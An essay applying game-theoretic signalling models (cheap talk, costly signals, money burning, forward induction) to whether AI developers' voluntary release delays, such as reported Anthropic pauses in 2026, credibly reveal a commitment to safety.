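# Can voluntary release delays credibly reveal an AI developer's safety priorities?

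## Why a delay might be believed when a promise is not

AI developers sometimes hold a model back and give safety as the reason. On 30 November 2026, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay training its next Claude model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that no specific incident prompted the decision. Amodei presented it as a way of holding the company to a higher standard.

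When a developer says it delayed a release for safety, outsiders want to know whether to believe it and what they can infer about the company. Game theorists call a fact about a player that other players cannot observe the player's *type*. Here, a developer's type is how much profit it would give up for safety. A *committed developer* would give up substantial profit to avoid harm even if nobody were watching. A *commercial developer* holds back a model only when doing so serves its profit or reputation. Both may delay a launch, since even a company that cares only about money has reason to avoid a scandal.

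Many people have a stake in knowing whether a developer prioritizes safety or only says so. The answer affects how closely regulators inspect, which offers recruits accept, and where customers and investors put their money. It also matters to rivals. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the policy researcher Brundage pointed out that a company finds it easier to be cautious when it knows its competitors are being cautious, and that without this knowledge every company has a motive to cut corners. Developers want to be believed because it brings them staff, sales, capital and perhaps lighter regulation. These benefits are the *reward for being trusted*. Inspections would help outsiders judge a developer, but Brundage noted that the information needed to reassure them may compromise security, privacy or trade secrets. Inspecting a company's current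 practices also doesn't show what it would sacrifice for safety next year.

### When talk informs and when it does not

A developer can easily say that it cares about safety. Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. Cheap talk can still be informative. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagined a worker, Sally, who knows her own ability, and a firm, Rayco, which must give her either a demanding job or an undemanding one. Rayco thinks she is equally likely to have high or low ability. If her ability is high, Sally gets a payoff of 2 from the demanding job and 0 from the undemanding one, which bores her. If it is low, she gets 0 from the demanding job, which she cannot cope with, and 1 from the undemanding one. In either case a lie would put her in the wrong job, so she has no reason to lie and Rayco can believe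 her.

Now suppose that one payoff changes, and a less able Sally would also get 2 from the demanding job because it pays better and Rayco cannot easily monitor performance. Sally will then claim high ability whether or not she has it. Rayco knows this, so it learns nothing from her claim and still considers both ability levels equally likely. It gives her the easy job because it gains 3 from putting a less able worker there and only 1 from putting an able worker in the demanding job. This hurts the able Sally, who gets 0 even though she told the truth.

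Committed and commercial developers both want the regulator to believe that they prioritise safety, and either can publish the same page of principles. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, gave the general result that if a speaker always wants the same one of two responses, talk conveys nothing in any equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour from which nobody gains by departing alone). Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, made this point about AI companies, arguing that declarations of ethical commitment can reveal ethical intent only if they reliably accompany ethical conduct.

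Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a speaker whose interests differ only somewhat from the listener's can still convey some information. Such a speaker reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in, and the listener can learn more when the two sides' preferences are closer. Some of what developers say may therefore be worth hearing. A developer and a regulator both lose if thieves steal a model and use it to shut down hospitals, so a developer's warning about that hazard can be credible. The same overlap of interests does not support a developer's account of its own character. Farrell and Rabin did concede that people seem to lie less, and to question each other less, than game theory suggests they should, but perhaps we should not assume the same honesty from a company with billions of dollars at stake.

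### Acts that sort people

A developer that cannot convince others with words may still convince them with a *signal*, an observable act from which others infer the developer's type. The standard example comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). In it, half of all workers produce 1 for an employer and half produce 2, and the employer cannot tell them apart before hiring. Education does not make workers more productive, but it costs the more productive workers less. An amount *y* of education costs them *y*/2, in money and effort, and costs the others *y*.

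Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everybody else. Less productive workers would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 if they studied, so they do better taking the wage of 1. Productive workers end up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 by studying, so they study. The employers' belief is correct, so it persists. This outcome is called *separating* because workers of different types act differently, so their actions reveal their type. In Spence's example, any threshold between 1 and 2 produces this outcome. Below 1, the less productive workers would study too, and above 2, nobody would.

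The opposite outcome is *pooling*, in which different types act alike, so observers cannot tell them apart by their actions. It can arise at the same threshold. If employers regard a worker without the education as merely average, they pay that worker 1.5. A productive worker would net only 1.25 from studying, so nobody studies and employers never see evidence that might change their minds. Pooling can also happen when everybody studies. Suppose employers pay 1 to anyone with less than 0.4 units of education and the average wage of 1.5 to anyone with at least 0.4. Both groups then get exactly 0.4 units, at real expense, and employers learn nothing from the diploma. The same would be true of an industry in which every company waited three weeks before each launch because not waiting would look reckless.

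Two points carry over to AI. A costly act is not necessarily informative, since much depends on what observers already expect. Signalling can also leave those who do it worse off, as with the productive worker who nets 1.25 by studying but would have had 1.5 if nobody signalled. Education sorts workers here because it costs the productive ones less. A delay can sort developers only if each extra week costs a committed developer less, all things considered, than a commercial one. Not every sacrifice meets this condition. In *money burning*, a player visibly destroys some of its own payoff to influence what others believe, and the cost is the same for every type of player, as Kartik observed in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*.

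### What "delay" can mean

Developers and journalists use the word "delay" for at least five different acts. These differ equally in cost to the developer and in how much outsiders can check.

| Act | What the developer gives up | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Postponing general release | Sales of the new model during the delay, and any customers who go to a rival meanwhile | That the model is not on sale, but not when it would have been ready |
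| Gated release: giving a model to selected organisations while withholding it from the public | Sales to everyone outside the group | The lack of public access, and whatever the company publishes about the model and its partners |
| Limiting internal use | Research speed, because staff cannot yet use the newest model to build the next one | Almost nothing, without an inspector or a whistleblower |
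| Pausing training | Research time and lead over rivals; sales only later, when the next model arrives late | The announcement, but not the original schedule |
| Cancelling a model | All future sales of that model | That the product never appears, but not how much of it returns in a later one |

A company that delays a release gives up what it would otherwise have earned or learned from that point on. Money already spent on training doesn't count, because it is gone whether or not the company sells the model. To estimate what the company gives up, an outsider needs to know what it would have done without the delay. A company gives up nothing by holding back a model that was not ready. It may give up less than it seems to by pausing a training run if it is short of chips and can use the idle ones to serve paying customers.

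Anthropic's announcement shows how little of this reaches the public. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reported that the company had moved pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. It had also adopted a 14-day wait before a new model may be used internally to help improve later ones. But Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also reported a paused release. A developer gives up different things by pausing training than by pausing a release, and a reader of the news that day could not have been sure which Anthropic had done.

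A gated release gives outsiders more to examine, but the motive can still be unclear. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to release to the public. According to CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, Anthropic gave selected technology partners access so that they could strengthen their defences before other developers had models with similar hacking skills. Other reasons to limit access later emerged. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had asked Anthropic not to expand access further, partly over security and partly because it worried that the company lacked the computing power to serve both more customers and the government. Caution, the government's request or a shortage of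 computing power would each have led Anthropic to limit access in the same way.

### Four ways for a signal to cost something

Scholars of international relations have studied costly signals closely because a government that threatens war has good reason to bluff. Fearon (1997) distinguished two kinds in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*. A leader can *sink costs* by doing something that is costly at once and whatever happens afterwards, such as mobilising troops. A leader can also *tie hands* by making a public threat that voters will punish them for abandoning, in which case the cost arises only if the leader backs down.

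Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these two kinds of cost differ both in when the sender pays and in whether the payment depends on the sender keeping its word. Combining these distinctions gives two more kinds. *Instalment costs* fall due in the future whether or not the sender follows through. The upkeep of a military base abroad is an example, whereas the cost of building the base is sunk. *Reducible costs* are paid up front, but the sender can offset them later by doing what it said it would do. A state that builds bomb shelters has spent the money whether or not it fights, but the shelters make a war less costly to it, so its threat to fight is more credible.

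Quek tested all four on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each read that an unnamed country had threatened war over a piece of territory, with a signal that cost it 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and then rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were these:

| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost (2) | High cost (10) |
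|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For sunk costs and tied hands, a small cost made the threat no more credible than no cost did, but a large cost made it more credible. Instalment costs did worst, since even the difference between no cost and a high cost was small enough to be chance. Only reducible costs raised credibility both from no cost to a small cost and from a small cost to a large one. Comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows, because the "no cost" ratings run from 3.11 to 4.45 although the threat was free in every row, so the wording must have mattered. Quek also told the respondents what the cost was, an advantage that nobody judging an AI company has.

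CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the same four kinds of signal to AI policy in 2023. Its examples include public commitments to test models (tied hands), large investments in testing facilities (sunk costs), continuing verification of AI systems (instalments), and investment in interpretable models (reducible costs). Release delays are harder to classify because most mix several kinds. Quek found that real signals between states usually do too.

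When a company announces a delayed release, the cost it faces is mainly an instalment cost, and CSET classed Anthropic's withholding of its first Claude model this way. Gated releases, training pauses and limits on internal use also carry instalment costs, which the company pays again with each new model. On the first day of a six-week delay, the company has paid nothing; it pays week by week and can stop. Quek distinguished instalments that a sender cannot escape, such as those on a base that would cost more to dismantle than to keep, from instalments that it may later decline to pay, and argued that a sender who could easily stop paying also needs some form of tied hands. Most delays are easy to stop in this way. However, the cost of the weeks that have already passed is sunk, so a delay becomes better evidence the longer it runs, provided that the model really was ready for release.

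Announcing a delay publicly makes it somewhat more credible, because a company that names a date or a condition and then breaks its word looks worse than one that promised nothing. But this constrains the company only to the extent that somebody can detect the breach. Customers would notice at once if a postponed model went on sale early, but hardly anyone outside the company would notice if a training run began two weeks ahead of schedule, or if engineers started using a new model on its ninth day instead of its fifteenth.

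Cancellation is the closest to a sunk cost, because the company gives up all of a model's future income in one decision, unless it later sells much the same model under another name. A delay can also carry a reducible cost, depending on how the company uses the time. If it spends the six weeks on security, that money is gone, but the company earns the most back by continuing to operate in the careful way the security was meant to support. Sales that are only postponed also reduce the cost of a delay, but they don't make it more convincing, because customers who waited will buy from a committed developer and a commercial one alike.

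## When a delay separates committed from commercial developers

Suppose two developers each have a model ready to sell, and each loses $100m in profit for every week it delays release. The commercial developer cares only about profit. The committed developer also cares about the harm it prevents by having its engineers fix flaws during the delay. It values preventing that harm at $60m a week, so its net loss is $40m a week. If outsiders come to believe that a developer is committed, their trust is worth $500m to it. These hypothetical figures are enough to calculate how long a delay must last to show that a developer is committed.

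The commercial developer will copy a delay if it costs less than the $500m reward. Each week costs it $100m, so it won't wait longer than 500/100 = 5 weeks. The committed developer's net cost is $40m a week, so it will wait up to 500/40 = 12.5 weeks. Suppose outsiders trust only a developer that waits eight weeks. The committed developer waits, giving up a net $320m to gain $500m. The commercial developer would give up $800m for the same reward, so it launches at once. The outcome is separating because outsiders can correctly tell the two companies apart. The same is true of any required delay from 5 to 12.5 weeks, assuming that the commercial developer launches at once when waiting would be equally profitable.

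For the general rule, let *R* be the reward, *k* the commercial developer's weekly loss, *c* the committed developer's weekly loss of profit, and *h* the weekly value that the committed developer places on the harm avoided. If *c* is larger than *h*, a delay of *d* weeks separates the two types when

*R*/*k* ≤ *d* ≤ *R*/(*c* − *h*)

The left-hand side is the point at which the commercial developer stops copying, and the right-hand side is the point at which the committed developer gives up. A range of delays lies between them only if *c* − *h* is smaller than *k*, meaning that an extra week has a lower net cost for the committed developer than for the commercial one. Economists call this the *single-crossing condition*. The name comes from a graph with weeks of delay on the horizontal axis and the reward on the vertical one. Each developer has a line connecting the combinations of delay and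 reward that it likes equally well. The commercial developer's line rises by $100m a week and the committed developer's by $40m, so the two can cross only once.

As in Spence's example, outsiders could settle on any threshold in the range, but an argument called forward induction favours the shortest. Suppose they expect a delay of ten weeks and a developer launches after six. A commercial developer would have lost $600m by waiting that long, which is more than the reward, so outsiders should conclude that this developer is committed. This reasoning lowers the required delay towards five weeks, at which the committed developer has a net gain of $300m.

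Whether the committed developer benefits from being able to signal by delaying depends on how much outsiders trusted it at the start. Suppose outsiders give the reward in proportion to their confidence that a developer is committed. If they start out 50% confident, each type gets $250m without delaying, and the committed developer does better by waiting five weeks. If they start out 70% confident, each type gets $350m without delaying, and the committed developer would be better off if outsiders drew no conclusions from delays.

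### How the range shrinks or disappears

Small changes to the figures can alter the result a great deal.

| What changes | Commercial developer copies up to | Committed developer accepts up to | Delays that separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 weeks | 12.5 weeks | 5 to 12.5 weeks |
| The reward is $2bn | 20 weeks | 50 weeks | 20 to 50 weeks |
| The committed developer values the harm avoided at only $20m a week | 5 weeks | 6.25 weeks | 5 to 6.25 weeks |
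| A rival launches an equally dangerous model after 3 weeks | 5 weeks | 6.8 weeks | 5 to 6.8 weeks |
| The commercial developer loses only $20m a week | 25 weeks | 12.5 weeks | None |

Separation is still possible when the reward is larger, but short delays no longer provide evidence of commitment. If trust is worth $2bn, a commercial developer would wait six weeks to earn it, so outsiders would have to demand 20. The more customers, investors and regulators reward a reputation for safety, the longer the delay they need to see first. The weekly cost would probably not stay at $100m for 20 weeks, since a model may be out of date by then.

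Competition raises the weekly cost of waiting for any developer, committed or not. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) presents a preliminary model of two competing developers in which the first to release takes more than half of the market. Both therefore release earlier than a monopolist would, and the larger the first mover's share, the earlier they release. A rival's launch can also reduce the harm that a delay prevents. If a rival starts selling an equally dangerous model after three weeks, the committed developer prevents little harm by waiting longer. Its loss then rises from $40m to $100m a week, so it reaches its limit at 6.8 weeks.

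The last row of the table describes a commercial developer that is short of computing power, so it could not serve many customers with a new model anyway. If this reduces its loss to $20m a week, it will copy a delay of up to 25 weeks. That is twice as long as the committed developer will tolerate, so no delay separates the two. Outsiders rarely know how short of chips a company is, so they may not know whether the first row or the last applies to it.

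### When the committed developer would wait anyway

A committed developer that has found a serious flaw may not regard the delay as a loss. Suppose each week of delay costs either type of developer $100m. The committed developer values the harm avoided at $120m a week for the first eight weeks, while its engineers fix the flaw, and at $60m a week after that, so it would wait eight weeks even if nobody were watching. A commercial developer would wait at most five weeks to earn a $500m reward for appearing committed. The eight-week delay therefore reveals that the developer is committed, even though the developer does not consider it a sacrifice.

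In general, an ordinary wait is informative if it lasts at least *R*/*k* weeks. What matters is how much the delay would have cost a commercial developer posing as a committed one, not how much it cost the company that delayed. With a reward of $2bn, eight weeks would no longer be enough. To be believed, the committed developer would have to add another 12 weeks that it considers wasteful, at a net cost of $480m.

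A sincere developer can also be unable to prove its sincerity. Suppose both types are short of computing power and lose $20m for each week they delay. The committed developer will wait as long as it values the harm avoided each week at more than $20m. But a commercial developer would wait up to 25 weeks for the reward, so outsiders can't tell from a ten-week delay which type a developer is.

### The developer's character or the model's danger

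All of this assumes that outsiders know how dangerous the model is, which they usually don't. A developer may delay a model because the company is careful or because the model is alarming. Suppose half of all developers are committed, and that they delay 30% of their models while commercial developers delay 20%. Out of 100 models from each type, outsiders would see 50 delays, 30 of them from committed developers. A delay thus raises the probability that a developer is committed from 50% to 60%. Of the 150 models launched on time, 70 would come from committed developers, so an on-time launch lowers the probability to about 47%.

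Even a long release record is only weak evidence that a developer is committed. If a developer delays three of its ten models, the average for a committed developer, the probability that it is committed rises only to 57%. If it delays two, the probability falls to 44%. These figures assume that outsiders know both types' delay rates and that each delay is independent, which makes the method look more informative than it is.

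Suppose the two rates arise because a fifth of all models are so dangerous that even a commercial developer delays them for fear of a scandal, and another tenth are worrying enough that only a committed developer delays them. Of the 50 delays, 40 then involve models from the most dangerous fifth. Outsiders who see a delay should raise their estimate that the model belongs in that fifth from 20% to 80%, but their estimate that the developer is committed by only ten points, so the delay is much better evidence about the model than about the company.

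An independent assessment of the model would therefore make the delay much easier to interpret. Outsiders could conclude that the developer is committed if testers placed the model in the tenth that only committed developers delay, but they would learn nothing about the developer if testers placed it in the most dangerous fifth, because either type would have waited.

A delay can even be evidence against a commitment to safety. A developer that tests carefully during training may find fewer unexpected problems at the end. If committed developers delay only 10% of their models for this reason and commercial ones still delay 20%, a delay lowers the probability that a developer is committed from 50% to 33%.

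*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies a related problem, in which people differ in two hidden ways and observers see only one action. A person's *natural action* is what they would do if nobody were drawing conclusions from it, and their *gaming ability* is how easily they can do more than that. A developer's natural action is the delay it would choose if unobserved. A chip shortage would increase its gaming ability, because it would lose less by waiting extra weeks. Frankel and Kartik found that as the stakes rise, observers learn more about gaming ability and less about natural actions.

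The simple version in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2020) shows why. In it, the observed action equals the natural action plus the product of gaming ability and the strength of the incentive. Suppose a careful developer has a natural delay of six weeks and a gaming ability of 1, while a careless one has a natural delay of two weeks and a gaming ability of 5. At an incentive of 0.5, the careful developer waits 6.5 weeks and the careless one 4.5. At 1, both wait seven weeks. At 2, the careful developer waits eight weeks and the careless one twelve, so ranking them by delay puts them in the wrong order.

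Frankel and Kartik's remedy is for observers to commit in advance to reacting less strongly than the evidence seems to warrant. In their model, if the two hidden traits are unrelated and the action is very easy to manipulate, the best reaction is about 79% as strong as the one observers would otherwise settle on. A regulator could write such a rule and keep to it, but customers and investors decide separately, so they will probably react in full. *Muddled Information* also warns that showing an action to additional observers can leave the existing ones worse informed. A regulator might therefore learn less from delays once the stock market starts rewarding them.

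There is evidence that higher stakes don't always have this effect. *Stakes and Signals* compared similar students in Brazil who took the same standardised test, either as a school accountability exam that mattered little to them or as an admission exam for top universities. The gap between rich and poor students was wider on the admission exam, as one would expect if wealthier families paid for preparation. But admission exam scores predicted how students did at university better than accountability exam scores did. Preparing for a test may itself reflect something useful at university. Likewise, if a company can sustain long delays because it has ample money and staff for testing, outsiders who care more about the safety of its models than about its motives have some reason to value that too.

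### What economists have learned about waiting

Most formal work on waiting as a signal concerns bargaining and investment. *Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (Admati and Perry, 1987) models bargainers who choose how long to wait between offers, and finds that they use the wait to show the strength of their position. The delay remains even if they could answer each other almost instantly.

The mechanism is clearest in Cramton's *Dynamic Bargaining with Transaction Costs* (1991), which builds on their set-up. A seller makes an offer to a buyer without knowing how much the buyer values the goods. A buyer who values them highly loses more from each week without a deal, so the single-crossing condition holds, and holding out for a low price is worthwhile only for a buyer with less to gain. Cramton calculated that, if haggling itself costs nothing, a buyer who values the goods at half as much as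 one barely willing to accept the seller's offer must wait until the deal has lost half its value to prove it.

Cramton acknowledged as a weakness that the seller in the model cannot revise her offer while the buyer stays silent, although she would want to. Outsiders who judge an AI developer can change their standard during the delay. A regulator might decide in week three that the delay has been long enough, or in week five that it wants ten weeks.

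People respond to delay in real negotiations. Fong and Waisman (2025), in *The Effects of Delay in Bargaining*, used data from millions of negotiations on eBay. To separate the effect of delay from the qualities of the item, they used the same person's behaviour in an earlier negotiation over something else. When a seller took twice as long as average to respond, the buyer was 6.3% less likely to make a counteroffer and the chance of a sale fell by 4.4%. When a buyer took twice as long, the seller was 5% more likely to accept. These effects are modest and consistent with people treating delay as a sign of bargaining power. However, Fong and Waisman could not tell whether delay signalled how much a person valued the item or how patient they were. Outsiders face much the same difficulty in telling a careful developer from one that does not urgently need the revenue.

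A company choosing when to launch a product resembles an investor choosing when to exercise an option. Grenadier and Malenko (2011), in *Real options signaling games with applications to corporate finance*, found that the wish to impress outsiders can distort this choice. Decision-makers act too early if they benefit when outsiders think the project is valuable, and too late if they benefit when outsiders think it is worth less. An AI developer that wants to raise money on the strength of its new model therefore has a reason to hurry, but it may also want a regulator to see it wait. How long it waits will depend partly on whether it needs funding or the regulator's goodwill more at the time.

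Bobtcheff and Levy (2015), in *More Haste, Less Speed?*, studied a case in which the single-crossing condition fails. An entrepreneur tests a project before investing in it with a bank loan, and grows more confident as long as the tests don't show that the project is bad. Some entrepreneurs learn faster from their tests than others, and each wants the bank to think they are a fast learner, because this makes credit cheaper. But both types may invest early, fast learners because they quickly become confident, and slow learners because their tests reveal too little to be worth waiting for. An AI company that launches promptly could likewise have excellent safety tests or useless ones.

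In their model, the timing is most informative when the gap between what the two types have learned is widest. Suppose a good tester finds an existing flaw at a rate of 0.4 per week and a poor tester at 0.1. The gap is widest after about 4.6 weeks, when the good tester has an 84% chance of having found the flaw and the poor tester 37%. After 20 weeks the poor tester has nearly caught up, and the chances are almost 100% and 86%. A very long testing period is therefore weaker evidence of good testing than a moderate one. If the poor tester's rate is only 0.02, the gap is widest after nearly eight weeks. The better type may have to invest earlier or later than it would like, depending on how slowly the worse type learns. Bobtcheff and Levy also found that an entrepreneur who puts in enough of their own money can invest at the date they would have chosen anyway, because a slow learner would then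 have too much at stake to copy them.

Timing also becomes less informative when every developer has the same excuse for delay. *Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd* (Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev, 2013) models managers who keep failing projects alive because abandoning them looks bad. When an industry-wide shock forces a few managers to abandon their projects, many others take the opportunity to abandon theirs too, including some whom the shock did not affect. Similarly, an AI developer whose model was late for ordinary reasons could postpone its release during an industry-wide security scare and look no worse than its rivals.

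### When an impostor has more to gain from trust

So far, trust has been worth $500m to both types. It may be worth more to a commercial developer, because that developer can use lighter regulation to cut corners where a committed one would not. If trust is worth $1.5bn to the commercial developer and still $500m to the committed one, the commercial developer will copy any delay of up to 15 weeks, but the committed developer will delay for at most 12.5 weeks, so again no delay separates them.

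*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) analyses an extreme version of this problem, with states in place of companies. In the model, the United States is about to acquire AI powerful enough to dominate its rivals. A restrained United States would gain nothing from dominating them, while an aggressive one would gain *V*. The United States first chooses a signal that lowers its own payoff by *m*. A rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which would reduce each side's payoff by *w*. If the rival does not attack, the United States acquires the technology and decides whether to use it to dominate its rivals.

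Patell and Guest worked through the four kinds of cost that Quek distinguished. Sunk costs and instalment costs never separate aggressive states from restrained ones. Both types of state want to avoid war, but the aggressive type wants to avoid it more, because peace also gives it the chance to dominate later. Any cost high enough to make an aggressive state accept war instead would make a restrained state accept it too.

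Tied hands differ in that the state incurs a penalty only if it breaks its word. If the penalty *m* is at least as large as *V*, neither type exploits its advantage, so the two types pool and the rival can hold off without knowing which it faces. For tied hands to reveal the type as well, an aggressive state must prefer an early war to acquiring the advantage and leaving it unused, perhaps because it fears that its rival will catch up. The penalty must then be at least *V* + *w*. Reducible costs, which a state recovers by keeping its word, give similar results. In one of Patell and Guest's examples, the United States places assets in escrow and loses them if it attacks.

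These results are a problem for release delays, whose cost comes mainly in instalments. In the numerical model, a delay can separate the two types of developer only because each week costs the committed one $40m and the commercial one $100m. In Patell and Guest's model, by contrast, the signal costs both types the same. The difference in the numerical model comes entirely from the harm that the delay avoids. If the developer does no useful safety work in the meantime, or if the AI model was already harmless, a delay costs both types the same and outsiders have no reason to take it as evidence of commitment.

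Companies are in some respects an easier case than states, because a government can fine an AI company or block its next launch, whereas a state that dominated the world could ignore any penalty. A regulator that cares more about how developers behave than about their motives might therefore do better to penalize broken promises heavily than to study delays. It would then have less need to know which developers are committed, although the penalties would not reveal this.

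Patell and Guest also considered what happens if the type can change after the signal. If a restrained state turns aggressive with probability *p*, and the rival would lose *L* if dominated, the rival should hold off only if *p* is no greater than *w*/*L*. The same arithmetic applies to a regulator. If misplaced trust would do ten times as much damage as continued inspections cost, the regulator should stop inspecting a developer that has proved its commitment only if the chance that it will later abandon that commitment is 10% or less. Chief executives leave and investors lose patience, so this is a demanding standard for any company over several years.

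### Developers that do not need to signal

A developer that never delays its releases is not necessarily the least committed. *Too Cool for School?* (Feltovich, Harbaugh and To, 2002) showed that if observers have other, imperfect information about quality, people of middling quality may signal to distinguish themselves from the worst, while the best do not. The best save the cost of signalling because they expect the other information to distinguish them from the worst, and this confidence sets them apart from the middling. The paper called this *countersignalling*, and its experiments found that people can learn to do it.

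In a hypothetical market, equal numbers of developers are reckless, middling and excellent. Being thought middling is worth $400m to a developer, being thought excellent is worth $500m, and being thought reckless is worth nothing. A five-week delay costs a reckless developer $500m and a middling or excellent one a net $200m. An outside auditor reports on every developer, and the report is good every time for excellent developers, 40% of the time for middling ones and 10% of the time for reckless ones.

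Suppose only middling developers delay. Outsiders who see a company launch on time with a good report can be 91% sure that it is excellent, so they give it about $455m worth of trust. An excellent developer launches on time, because if it delayed, outsiders would think it was middling and it would net only $200m. A middling developer that launched on time would have a 40% chance of getting the $455m, worth $182m on average, so it prefers to delay and net $200m. A reckless developer would lose $100m by delaying, so it launches on time and hopes to get a good report by luck.

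In this situation, the safest and the most dangerous developers both launch on schedule, and only the auditor's reports distinguish them. If the reports were uninformative, outsiders would consider any developer that launched on time equally likely to be either type and give it $250m worth of trust. Middling developers would then also launch on time, since they net only $200m by waiting.

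## Money burning and forward induction

A regulator may want to know what kind of company a developer is, but a rival mainly wants to know what the developer will do next. If one lab slows down, the other can slow down too or pull ahead, and its choice depends on whether it expects the first lab to stay slow. Even labs that know each other's payoffs exactly can be unsure what the other will do, because the game between them may have more than one equilibrium.

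Some game theorists have argued that a player can settle the matter by giving something up. Suppose a player turns down a sure payoff of 2 to play a game that will probably end with either 5 or 1 for her. She would hardly give up 2 to get 1, so her opponent should expect her to go for the 5. This reasoning, called forward induction, also favours the shortest convincing delay. *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages* (Blume, Kriss and Weber, 2016) traces the idea to Elon Kohlberg in 1981. Kohlberg and Mertens developed it in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria* (1986), a paper on which equilibria would hold up if players reasoned carefully about each other's moves.

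### Why the option to burn can be enough

Van Damme's *Stable Equilibria and Forward Induction* (1989) and Ben-Porath and Dekel's *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice* (1992) independently applied this reasoning to money burning. A game between two hypothetical labs, Alder and Birch, illustrates their result. Both labs would benefit from a common safety test, and they choose their tests at the same time. If both adopt Alder's test, Alder gets 3 and Birch gets 1. If both adopt Birch's test, Alder gets 1 and Birch gets 3. If they adopt different tests, both get 0. Either test could become the standard. Game theorists call this structure the *battle of the sexes*.

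Now let Alder publicly burn 1 before the two labs choose. Alder's payoffs are then:

| Alder's strategy | Birch adopts Alder's test | Birch adopts its own test |
|---|---|---|
| Burn nothing, adopt Alder's test | 3 | 0 |
| Burn nothing, adopt Birch's test | 0 | 1 |
| Burn 1, adopt Alder's test | 2 | −1 |
| Burn 1, adopt Birch's test | −1 | 0 |

A strategy is *weakly dominated* if another does at least as well whatever the opponent does, and better in at least one case. The players can strike out such strategies, then look for others that have become dominated in the smaller game.

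1. If Alder burns 1 and adopts Birch's test, it gets at most 0. It would get at least 0, and perhaps 1, by adopting Birch's test without burning anything. So Alder will not burn and then adopt Birch's test.
2. If Birch sees Alder burn 1, it should therefore expect Alder to adopt Alder's test. Birch gets 1 by doing the same and 0 otherwise, so it does the same.
3. Alder can now count on 2 if it burns. It won't burn nothing and then adopt Birch's test, which would give it at most 1.
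4. If Birch sees Alder burn nothing, it should therefore still expect Alder to adopt Alder's test, and again it does the same.
5. Alder gets 3 if it burns nothing and 2 if it burns, so it burns nothing.

Alder gets its favourite outcome without burning anything. Having the option to burn is enough because it gives Alder a way to secure 2, and once Birch understands this, it can no longer believe that Alder would settle for 1. Any amount from 0.25 to 2 would work here. If the amount were smaller, Alder might burn it and still adopt Birch's test, and if it were larger, burning would leave Alder with less than the 1 it could get by giving in.

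Sometimes no single amount of money burning can secure the better outcome. In one of Ben-Porath and Dekel's examples, both players get 90 if they coordinate on the better of two options, 72 if they coordinate on the worse one, and 0 if they fail to coordinate. A player can guarantee herself 40 on average by randomizing with the right odds. Burning therefore proves that she expects the 90 only if she burns at least 32, since 72 − 32 = 40. But burning that much would leave her with at most 58, which is less than 72, so if she burns nothing, she might still be willing to accept the worse option.

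A choice of several amounts solves this. Suppose she can burn 40, 30 or 15. If she burns 40, she must be going for the 90, because settling for the worse option would leave her with 32. Burning 40 therefore secures her 50. If she burned 30 and settled, she would have 42, which is less than 50, so burning 30 also shows that she is going for the 90 and secures her 60. In the same way, burning 15 secures her 75. Settling for 72 without burning anything is now worse than burning 15, so her opponent should expect her to go for the 90 even if she burns nothing.

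Ben-Porath and Dekel proved a general version of this result for games where only one player can burn, but they doubted that it would often apply, because usually the other player can burn too. If Alder burns 1 to insist on its own test, Birch can burn something in reply to insist on the other test. They showed that when players take turns burning, the player who can burn last has the advantage. This problem does not arise when a player signals a fact about itself, because an opponent cannot change that fact by burning something.

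### Two labs that could race or pace

Suppose Alder and Birch each decide whether to race or to *pace*, which means slowing development so that safety work can keep up. If both pace, each gets 4. A lab that races gets 3 whatever the other does, and a lab that paces alone gets 0. Neither lab gains by switching alone when both pace or when both race. Alder should pace only if it is at least 75% sure that Birch will, since 0.75 × 4 = 3. Two labs that would prefer that both pace may therefore race because each doubts the other will pace.

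Now suppose Alder publicly burns 0.5, perhaps by holding back a finished model for a few weeks with no benefit to safety. If it then raced, it would get 2.5, less than the 3 it could have had by racing without burning. Birch should conclude that Alder intends to pace, and should pace too, which gives Alder 3.5. As with the safety tests, the same reasoning applies if Alder burns nothing. Racing would then give it 3, but it could have had 3.5 by burning and pacing, so Birch should expect it to pace anyway. Both labs then pace, and each gets 4.

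This conclusion is less secure if both labs can burn at the same time. Alder might burn 0.5 and plan to pace only if Birch burns nothing. If Birch has the same plan, both burn and then race, and each gets 2.5, which is worse than if neither had been able to burn. Eliminating dominated strategies does not rule out this outcome. Ben-Porath and Dekel found the same problem in a similar game, even though both players agreed on the best outcome.

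Blume and colleagues showed that a stronger version of forward induction can still select an outcome. The players start with an expected outcome, and if one of them does something else, the other considers why. Suppose both labs expect to race without burning, for a payoff of 3 each. If Alder unexpectedly burns 0.5, it must hope to end up with at least 3, which it can do only by pacing, so Birch should pace. Now suppose both expect to burn and then pace, for 3.5 each. If Alder unexpectedly burns nothing, it must hope for at least 3.5, so again it must intend to pace, and it has saved the 0.5. Among the equilibria in which the labs don't randomise, only the one where both pace and neither burns passes this test.

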